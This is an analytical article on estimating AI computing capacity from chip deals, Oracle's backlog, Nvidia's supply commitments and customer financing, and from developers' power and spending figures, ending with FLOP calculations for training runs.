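| Non-cancellable commitment | The buyer, which owes the money even if it no longer wants the goods | Micron's take-or-pay contracts |
| Backlog | Both sides of a signed contract, as long as the customer can pay | Oracle's $553 billion in February 2026 |
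| Delivered capacity | No promise left to keep | 590 megawatts of IT power at Abilene in March 2026 |

A rich company's plan can be better evidence of future purchases than a startup's binding contract. Amazon plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. At the earlier range of $49,000 to $113,000 per Rubin GPU, they would cost $98 billion to $226 billion. At its 2026 rate, Amazon would spend about $440 billion on capex over those two years, so it could easily afford the lower figure. The higher figure would take about half of that budget, which seems too much for a company that also buys Trainium chips and warehouses.

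### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four suppliers between July and October 2025.

| Partner | What the 2025 agreement promised | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems, the first in late 2026, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in stages | A smaller investment replaced the $100 billion plan; Nvidia backed a site in Ohio that opens from 2028 |
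| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips, the first in the second half of 2026, with OpenAI able to earn up to 160 million AMD shares | The deadline for starting the first gigawatt was the end of the year |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, from late 2026 to the end of 2029 | The first chip, Jalapeño, was shipping by August |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts of data centers beyond Abilene, reportedly for $300 billion over about five years | Abilene was partly running; the $300 billion contract reportedly starts in 2027 |

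The Nvidia agreement has changed the most. It was a letter of intent, and Nvidia warned in its next quarterly report that the deal might change or not go through, as Wccftech noted. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and OpenAI had dropped the $100 billion plan in favor of a $30 billion investment. Stargate, the joint venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, also appears to be largely defunct, according to Epoch AI, although the Abilene site still uses the name.

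In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI would be the customer for 8 gigawatts of IT power at the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build and own the site. People quote three different sizes for the campus. SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation, which supports 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia has so far backed only the first 4.25 gigawatts.

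The four agreements of 2025 and the Ohio campus add up to 38.5 gigawatts, but this sum may count some capacity twice, because the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom agreements cover chips, while the Oracle and Ohio agreements cover sites that will house chips. Ohio will hold only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions, so its 8 gigawatts could be most of the 10 gigawatts in the 2025 Nvidia letter, though Nvidia's announcement doesn't connect the two. If the chips at Ohio and at Oracle's new sites all come from the three chip agreements, the total is 26 gigawatts. The roughly 0.6 gigawatts at Abilene don't count toward the 26 because they use Blackwell chips, which came before the generations covered by those agreements.

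AMD's first gigawatt should be easy to see in its accounts because, at an assumed 2,500 watts per chip, it would amount to 400,000 chips. That is at least three and a half times what AMD probably sold in the third quarter of 2025.

The agreements also far exceed OpenAI's recent spending. At Kress's figure of $40 billion of Nvidia revenue per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $400 billion, about 25 times OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025. OpenAI can't pay for that without rapid growth and a lot of outside money.

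### Two plausibility tests

An analyst can often tell what a deal covers by dividing its value by the number of chips and comparing the result with the going price. Oracle's reported $40 billion for 400,000 GB200 chips works out to $100,000 a chip. At the going price of about $50,000, the chips would cost about $20 billion, which suggests that the deal covers more than chips.

Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may include an expansion beyond 400,000 chips or equipment other than computers. The second explanation fits the usual breakdown of data center costs. If servers are 50 to 65% of the upfront cost, as estimated earlier, a site with $20 billion of servers would cost $31 billion to $40 billion. But Oracle doesn't own the Abilene buildings, so in that case $40 billion would be the project's cost rather than Oracle's. Oracle's capex for all its projects was only about $35 billion in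 the year to November 2025.

The reported number of chips was also a planned figure, and the plan was behind schedule. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, that is around 200,000 chips, half the reported number. An analyst who divided $40 billion by $50,000 per chip would have recorded 800,000 chips, four times that estimate.

The other test converts electrical power into a number of chips. Broadcom's chief executive said in March 2026 that Anthropic was off to a good start on 1 gigawatt of TPU computing for the year, which Epoch AI reads as a delivery target. A v7 TPU is rated at 960 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.7 to allow for other computing equipment, giving roughly 1,700 watts per chip. One gigawatt is therefore enough for about 600,000 chips.

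Anthropic's orders through Broadcom came to $21 billion, or $35,000 for each of those 600,000 chips, nearly three times the $12,000 that Google pays. The main reason is probably that the orders covered more than chips. Tan told investors in December 2025 that the first $10 billion order was for racks of TPUs, which also contain networking, ordinary processors, cooling and power equipment.

The orders could also cover more than one gigawatt. Morgan Stanley's forecast for Google's sales of complete TPU systems implies about $26 billion per gigawatt, so $21 billion would buy 0.8 gigawatts. A Bernstein analyst calculated $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt from Broadcom's forecasts, so the same amount would buy 1.8 to 1.9 gigawatts. One gigawatt is between these estimates and therefore consistent with $21 billion of orders, but the estimates are too far apart for a precise check.

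The mistake to avoid is dividing $21 billion by the price of a bare chip. This gives 1.75 million TPUs, or about 4 million H100e, compared with 1.4 million H100e for 600,000 chips. It would also require about 3 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026, if analysts are right that the total will exceed 4 million. (The Broadcom orders are only part of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.)

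### Oracle's backlog

Oracle's backlog was $455 billion at the end of August 2025, $523 billion three months later and $553 billion at the end of February 2026. If OpenAI's contract is worth the reported $300 billion, it makes up more than half of the February total. Whether the backlog turns into revenue therefore depends as much on OpenAI's ability to pay as on Oracle's ability to build data centers.

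Backlog is future rent over the whole contract, so converting it to a number of chips requires the contract's length. Spread over five years, $300 billion is $60 billion a year, which would rent about 2.3 million GB200 chips at the $26,280 annual rate used earlier. The power figure gives a similar result, since 4.5 gigawatts at 2,080 watts per chip is enough for about 2.2 million. Dividing the whole $300 billion by one year's rent would wrongly give over 11 million chips.

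Those two figures match, so the contract looks internally consistent, but the chips will probably be newer and more expensive than the GB200. The match also gives no information about timing. In November 2025, Oracle expected to earn only about a tenth of its backlog within twelve months.

Growth in Oracle's backlog also doesn't always mean more capex for Oracle. Oracle said most of the increase in the quarter to February 2026 came from contracts under which customers either pay for the chips in advance or supply their own. If the customer supplies the chips, they appear in the customer's accounts, and an analyst who adds chips inferred from Oracle's backlog to those in the customer's accounts will count them twice.

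### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia has almost no backlog in the accounting sense. In July 2026 it had $3.2 billion of unearned revenue from contracts longer than a year, according to its quarterly report. Customers had also paid $2.8 billion in advance for products they hadn't received. Neither amount helps much in forecasting Nvidia's revenue, because the company sells more than $80 billion of data-center equipment a quarter.

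Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are a better early signal, because it has to order memory and factory capacity long before it sells a chip. These commitments stood at $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a copy of the company's commentary published by Boardroom Alpha. They reached $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. The October figure was $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

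The commitments therefore grew almost eightfold in a year in which Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled. Nobody should conclude that chip production will grow eightfold. Much of the increase comes from longer contracts, as the July schedule shows:

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
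| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

Higher prices explain some of the rest. Kress said the rise from $119 billion to $279 billion was mainly for memory, which has become much more expensive. Some of the money pays for factory expansion. According to an Nvidia press release, one set of agreements supports more production at Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which make substrates, the layered boards that sit under a chip package.

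Analysts can still use the schedule to test a forecast. In August, Huang said that supply would let Nvidia "confidently deliver 70%" revenue growth the following year and that demand was higher, according to Fortune (2026). The company's November forecast for the final quarter implies fiscal 2027 revenue of about $424 billion, so 70% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $720 billion. At a 72% gross margin, making those products would cost Nvidia around $200 billion. In July it had committed to $87 billion of supplies for that year, less than half of that amount.

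The forecast could still be right, because Nvidia had time to order more. According to Shilov, it added $111 billion of commitments in the next three months and raised the forecast. Supplies can also arrive a year before the finished products are sold. The $92 billion due in the second half of fiscal 2027 is about $26 billion more than the cost of the products Nvidia expected to sell in those six months, based on its reported and forecast margins. Some of the difference probably went into products for fiscal 2028.

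Nvidia's inventory also looks more like that of a company preparing to make new products than one struggling to sell old ones. Between January and July 2026, its raw materials tripled to $11.3 billion, while its finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion.

Some of the agreements behind these commitments let Nvidia cancel, reschedule or adjust the supplies, possibly at a cost, until it places a firm order. As a group, the commitments are firmer than a purchase order but less firm than a non-cancellable commitment, and the filing doesn't show how much of the total is firm.

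Larger totals are less useful for counting chips. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, described a total of $581 billion in supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings after the July quarter. Shilov gives $540 billion of commitments to suppliers and customers in October. The later total is lower even though supply commitments had risen by $111 billion, so the two must cover different things. Both mix money for making chips with money that helps customers.

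### When the seller helps the buyer pay

Nvidia gives some of its customers several kinds of financial support because, as Kress said in August, many AI clouds and developers are growing faster than their finances allow.

The simplest form of supplier financing is buying shares. Nvidia added a net $31 billion of shares in private companies in the first half of fiscal 2027, compared with less than $1 billion a year earlier. Even if those companies had spent all that money on Nvidia chips, it would have accounted for only 19% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in those six months, and some of them don't buy chips at all. The value of Nvidia's holdings is a worse measure of this support because it includes gains in share prices, which came to $23.7 billion in the same period.

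But shares can increase sales by more than their cost, because they let a customer borrow more. Suppose a neocloud has $2 billion of its own and lenders will cover half the price of its chips. It can buy $4 billion of them. If Nvidia invests $1 billion, the neocloud has $3 billion and can buy $6 billion. If Nvidia also guarantees part of the debt, and lenders then agree to cover 70% of the price, it can buy $10 billion:

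purchases = own funds / (1 − share borrowed) = $3 billion / 0.3 = $10 billion

At $40,000 each, the neocloud gets 250,000 chips instead of 100,000. All 250,000 exist and can train models, so an estimate based on Nvidia's revenue correctly counts them. But an analyst who projects the $10 billion forward assumes that Nvidia will keep providing support. If that support stops, purchases could fall even if customers want just as much computing.

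Nvidia also promises to rent computing from some of the cloud companies that buy its chips. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud company can take the capacity back, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. These agreements totaled $36 billion in July 2026. Nvidia had also signed $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies.

Slower payment is another form of credit. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45, according to Tunguz. At about $1.06 billion of sales a day, the extra 15 days amount to $16 billion of short-term lending. Nvidia normally expects payment soon after delivery but gives some customers with strong credit ratings 90 days to a year for large projects. Nvidia has delivered the chips either way, so slower payment delays its cash receipts without changing the chip count.

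#### The Ohio guarantee

The largest piece of support is Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of debt and also arrange $350 billion of financing for the chips. By August the guarantee had shrunk to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), and Nvidia signed it with a cap of $105 billion. Much of the cut came from backing 4.25 gigawatts instead of the campus's full 8. The guarantee per gigawatt fell from about $31 billion to about $25 billion.

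The $105 billion guarantee covers defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults. It doesn't buy any chips. The guarantee grows as SB Energy finishes each of nine construction phases, starting in fiscal 2029, then declines over the 20-year leases. It ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. Kress added in November that it applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

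Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, although its maximum exposure had reached $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Adding that amount to AI spending would be wrong, because most of it covers obligations that don't exist yet.

In return, Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of hardware at the site. That is $100,000 to $133,000 for each of the 1.5 million GPUs, so the revenue must include networking and other equipment. Later generations would replace earlier ones, so adding several together would overstate how many chips the site holds at once. None of these generations should be included in a chip count for 2026 or 2027.

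#### How much demand is left without the support

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia funds companies that then buy its chips. In *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026), Columbia Business School professor Kathryn Harrigan says the support makes it harder to judge what demand would be without it. Estrada also cites reports that Kress questioned internally how Nvidia chose borrowers and valued its guarantees. In November, Kress told investors that the company would be "disciplined and selective in our support."

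The accounts don't show how much demand for AI chips depends on supplier financing. Hyperscalers provided 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the latest quarter, and most of them can fund their own purchases. But some of what they buy is for OpenAI, whose ability to pay for the computing it rents depends on investors, including Nvidia. In August, Nvidia also announced plans with six Wall Street firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to its results release. The plans are subject to final agreements, so they belong with the letters of intent near the top of the first table.

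OpenAI earns AMD shares as it deploys AMD's chips, so the shares act as a discount. US accounting rules generally require a company to subtract from its revenue the value of shares it gives a customer. An analyst who divides AMD's reported revenue by the full price of a chip will therefore count too few chips.

### The SEC inquiry into Nvidia

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inquiry into Nvidia's accounting became public in November 2026 and is reportedly at an early stage. Reuters' sources said enforcement staff were looking at potential accounting issues (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the inquiry includes whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, but neither Reuters nor The New York Times could identify the accounting issues. The SEC has announced no finding and declined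 to comment.

Press reports on the US accounting probe of Nvidia have pointed to a change in how the company reports revenue by country, which removed Singapore from its list. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026) says it is unclear whether the probe is related to that change. Even if it is, the change didn't affect total revenue, so estimates of how many chips Nvidia sold would stay the same.

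## Estimating how much computing each AI developer uses

Deals and guarantees show how much computing developers hope to have. Chip ownership alone isn't enough to estimate how much they already use, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing. At the end of 2025, Google owned nearly three times as much computing as OpenAI was using, but much of it served cloud customers, advertising and search. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see.

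Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the computing that five developers use for research, training and inference. A chip counts as used if it is running and available to the developer, even if it sits idle for part of the day. These are the September 2026 estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Starting point | Median | 90% interval | Most important guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its disclosed power capacity | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | No single one |
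| Google DeepMind | Google's chips | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | DeepMind's share of Google's computing |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Whether that estimate is right |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | The lab's share of Meta's computing |
| SpaceXAI | Two data centers in Memphis | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | How much of the newest phase was running |

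The estimate for OpenAI is higher than the one for DeepMind, but if their errors are independent, the intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more computing.

### OpenAI by power and by spending

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), gave figures of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

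To turn power into computing, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling outside China, after a deployment lag. It estimates that a Hopper chip needs about 1,453 watts of IT power and a GB200 about 2,090. At the end of 2025, the modeled fleet had 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. At 1 H100e per Hopper and 2.53 per Blackwell, the computing power per watt is:

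(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) / (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) = 0.000945 H100e

That is 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million for 1,900 megawatts. The full simulation also includes some older A100s, which provide less computing per watt, and gives 1.74 million. The deployment lag, the power drawn by equipment outside the servers, and the accuracy of OpenAI's own figure can each change the result by roughly 15% in either direction.

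The second method starts from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a constant rate over the two years, it had reached about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gets a median of 1.64 million H100e from this method, which corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour:

$24.4 billion / ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) = 1.64 million H100e

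Using $16.3 billion, without the year-end adjustment, would give an estimate of 1.1 million, which is closer to OpenAI's average for the year. The estimate is equally sensitive to the price. In an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, but older contracts were more expensive, and a cloud bill can include other services. The estimate would be 2.1 million at $1.30 and 1.4 million at $2. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the spending method is 1.14 to 2.41 million.

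The two results are only 6% apart, but they aren't fully independent. Both are based on figures that probably came from OpenAI, the assumption that it rented mostly Nvidia chips, and the rated speed of those chips. Both also probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers.

OpenAI didn't say whether its 1.9 gigawatts was IT power alone or included cooling and other building loads. If it included them, the fleet could have been as small as about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI chose IT power partly because the result was closer to the spending estimate, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's simulation still includes a 10% chance that the figure covered the other loads.

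The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a particular date, while annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate. There is also some doubt about what the spending covers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes leaked accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That is about as much as the reported cloud bill for all suppliers, so some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for something other than computing.

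### Anthropic

The estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity depends on a competitor. A memo from OpenAI, obtained by Bloomberg, put OpenAI at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic at 1.4, according to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*. OpenAI sent the memo to its investors under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*), so it had a reason to make Anthropic look small. When reporters asked Anthropic for comment, it referred them to its chief financial officer's remarks about a new deal for 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 (Quartz, 2026), but those remarks don't help estimate its capacity in 2025.

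Epoch AI estimates the total power at 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts and assumes that about 52% of it went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide 977. The average is about 860 H100e per megawatt, so 1.4 gigawatts provides 1.2 million H100e. The mix of chips affects this estimate much less than the total power does. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, while moving from the top of the power range to the bottom cuts it almost in half.

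Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although according to the memo it had 74% as much power. Under the same constant-growth assumption, it was spending about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 720,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's 90% interval.

To afford 1.19 million H100e, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03 per H100e-hour. That is possible, because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's. Spending could also have risen sharply late in the year, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even at that rate, $12 billion a year, it could pay no more than $1.15 per H100e-hour. So if OpenAI's figure is wrong, it may be too high, even though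 OpenAI's motives would suggest a figure that is too low.

The location of the chips somewhat supports the higher number. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 at Amazon's Indiana and Mississippi campuses. The power model implies about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2 in total, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs.

There is no power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's fleet from spending and gets 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The 2025 estimate of 1.19 million is 5.7 times as large. Some of that growth may come from the change of method, because Anthropic's spending rate only about tripled over the year, and at a constant rental price its fleet would have done the same.

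Estimating chip counts from spending has become harder in 2026. About half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter was for short-term capacity, at much higher prices than its multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If all the capacity cost $1.50 per H100e-hour, the bill would cover 3 million H100e for the quarter. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much, it would cover only 2.2 million. You's finding that Anthropic's computing spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold doesn't mean that Anthropic's fleet was growing faster by the same margin.

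### Google DeepMind and Meta's lab

For DeepMind, the calculation starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and assumes that 69% were running. That leaves 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer said about half of its machine-learning computing served the cloud business in 2025, without saying whether she meant half the power, the cost or the computing speed. The next step is to guess how much of each half DeepMind used:

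0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Taking 46% of the running chips gives about 1.58 million H100e. DeepMind's share of the cloud half is the computing that runs its Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI thinks this needed less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic probably led Google in that market and used less than 1 million for all its inference.

The evidence for the other half is weaker. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, some of it on about 900,000 H100e of computing. If DeepMind's research used a similar amount of computing, it took about half of Google's internal computing, and consumer versions of Gemini would add to that. But the $16.8 billion also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google's computing is cheaper than OpenAI's, so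 the spending can't be converted into a number of chips with any precision.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's computing. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its computing goes to its cloud business. That half doesn't include DeepMind's training, so only 10% of the total would be left for search, advertising, YouTube recommendations and Gemini's consumer users. Either SemiAnalysis used a different measure or its estimate is too high.

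Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of the total was between 32% and 67%. With everything else fixed at its median, varying the share across that range gives 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e. This covers most of the published interval, so better data on Google's chip purchases would narrow it only slightly.

The share of Meta's computing that its lab uses is also hard to estimate. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which roughly 1.72 million were running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of them to the lab, with a range of 33% to 81%. It calls this guess "vibe-sy". Most of the other chips run the systems that recommend posts and choose ads. These are also large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, so even Meta might find it hard to separate its frontier AI precisely from its other work.

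Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business. Frontier AI could still have received more than half of the chips, because core spending includes things other than AI. Suppose 70% of capex was for AI and 51% was for the core business. The core's 51% would include the 30% that wasn't for AI, leaving 21% for recommendation systems. Frontier AI would then have the other 49% of capex, or 70% of the AI spending.

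Other evidence points to a roughly even split. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs were used for recommendation systems, and SemiAnalysis estimates that about half of the computing Meta added that year went to the lab. The lab's share may have been rising by December, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised it "industry-leading levels of compute" after hiring many expensive researchers.

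The total for Meta's lab includes about 90,000 H100e of rented computing. Meta had signed large cloud deals by then, but they had hardly begun. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show that only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each provided more than 10% of revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of what its contract would eventually require.

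### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's computing is easier to estimate because most of its chips were at two sites that SpaceX has described in detail. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and the first phase of Colossus 2 about 278,000, for a total of 554,000. Epoch AI adds 30,000 to 120,000 for rented computing and smaller sites, based on limits it derives from SpaceX's prospectus.

The main uncertainty is whether a second phase of Colossus 2, also with a capacity of 278,000 H100e, was partly running on December 31. Epoch AI's model, based on satellite images, still showed only the first phase in January 2026, so Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of the second was ready. Its methodology page lists a median of 635,000 H100e and an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, while its announcement of the same data lists the 615,000 and narrower interval in the table. The difference is small, but anyone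 quoting the estimate should specify which version they used.

For 2026, an analyst also has to subtract the capacity that SpaceX's tenants use. Anthropic and Google have agreements for at least 560,000 of the 1.4 million H100e that the two sites had by mid-year, which would leave SpaceXAI with less than 850,000 before any expansion.

### Models sold through clouds

Customers can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from cloud companies as well as from the developers. The chips that serve customers who buy through a cloud company could reasonably count as the developer's computing, because they run its models, or as the cloud company's, because the developer can't switch them to research.

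The two developers account for these sales differently. Anthropic records all the revenue, pays for the computing, and gives the cloud company a share of what is left, so its reported spending probably already includes this computing. Microsoft paid for the computing behind its own sales of OpenAI's models and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. It stopped sharing that revenue after a renegotiation in April 2026.

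In May 2026, Epoch AI suggested adding roughly 25% to each developer's total to include these chips. By September it had concluded that Anthropic's estimate needed no addition, and that the cloud sales accounted for only about 10% of Anthropic's computing. The 10% figure is based on the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid to cloud partners in 2025. If those payments were 20 to 40% of the revenue from the cloud sales, the revenue was $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, near the bottom of that range. Using $1.8 billion would almost double the cloud sales' share of Anthropic's computing.

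The published estimates therefore include cloud sales for Anthropic but probably not for OpenAI, which makes the gap between them look smaller. In those estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing as Anthropic. Removing 10% from Anthropic's total raises the ratio to 1.6. Adding the full 25% to OpenAI's total instead raises it to 1.8, though Epoch AI now considers 25% a high estimate.

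### A minority of the world's computing

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. It estimated that the first three together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 20 to 30% of the 12 to 16 million then running. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, and if their AI labs used around half of that, they added roughly another 15%. Models sold through cloud providers might add as much as 5%.

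The September medians support the finding, adding up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world total, if chips start running one quarter after sale. With a two-quarter lag, the world total falls to 12 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab also fall, which brings the five developers to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Adding 25% to OpenAI's estimate to account for Microsoft's sales would then bring them to just over half. The five therefore probably account for a minority of the world total, but this is not certain.

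The rest of the world's computing ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and AI for images, video and biology, among other things. Epoch AI didn't try to estimate each use's share.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had not published newer estimates by developer, and its *Leading AI companies* still listed the September 9 version. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis provided the closest thing to an outside check when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with less than 2. This fits Epoch AI's figures, though "less than 2" is a weak test of its 1.4-gigawatt estimate for Anthropic.

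Patel mostly disagrees about how long the finding will hold. He expects each company to have over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and estimates that together they are taking about 30% of the computing added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% of that added in 2027. If those shares also apply to H100e, and the running total grows 2.5-fold each year from 16 million, the two companies' share would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to about 25% a year later and 34 to 40% at the end of 2027. The two would still have less than half, but together with the other three developers they could easily have more than half. In 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the largest two or three developers would each reach 15 to 20% of the world total. OpenAI had 11 to 15% by the end of that year, depending on the lag.

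Patel also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could control most of the world's usable computing by the end of 2028. In The AI Corner's account of the arithmetic, leading developers would triple their power each year, from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 54 at the start of 2029, while the world total would only double each year. OpenAI itself planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to the memo to investors.

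## From chips to FLOP and training runs

An estimate of how many chips a developer uses doesn't give the size of its training runs. The formula for a single run is:

FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and achieves 40% of that speed:

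200,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The 40% is the utilization, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. AI 2027 also assumes 40%. The run takes 432 million chip-hours, which would cost about $860 million at $2 each.

### Which input matters most

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the least certain input adds the most uncertainty to the result. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

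*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15 to 35% in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It assumes a lower range, 5 to 20%, in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers, because the model spends much of that stage generating the answers.

The table applies these ranges to the example, changing one input at a time. For the number of chips, it uses the same proportional spread as the GPT-4.5 estimate.

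| Input | Range | Result, in 10^26 FLOP | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 126,000–316,000 | 3.9–9.7 | 2.5 |
| Days | 90–165 | 6.2–11.3 | 1.8 |
| Utilization, pretraining | 15–35% | 2.3–5.4 | 2.3 |
| Utilization, reinforcement learning | 5–20% | 0.8–3.1 | 4.0 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 6.2 or 12.3 | 2.0 |

For pretraining, the chip count contributes the most uncertainty, but only slightly more than utilization. If satellite images or a prospectus establish the chip count, utilization becomes the main uncertainty. The ranges for chips, days and pretraining utilization all span the 10th to the 90th percentile. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

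Utilization is harder to estimate for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu's appendix gives 1 to 10%, not 5 to 20%, so the published range is in doubt. The 15 to 35% range for pretraining is also deliberately low, because it describes the H800, which has slower links between chips than the H100.

### The traps in rated speed

The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, because 8-bit numbers are less precise. An analyst has to use the speed for the number format the developer used in training. Denain and Wu assume 16 bits unless the developer says otherwise, and only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8 bits.

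Nvidia's specification sheets often give speeds that assume sparse data. If two of every four numbers in a block are zero, the chip can skip them and work twice as fast, but training runs rarely meet that condition. The H100's sparse 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, the same as its ordinary 8-bit speed, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which one it is. Its sparse 8-bit speed is 3,958 trillion FLOP per second. Using that speed in the example by mistake gives 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the correct total.

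Analysts also define H100-equivalents differently. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. AI 2027 uses Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8).

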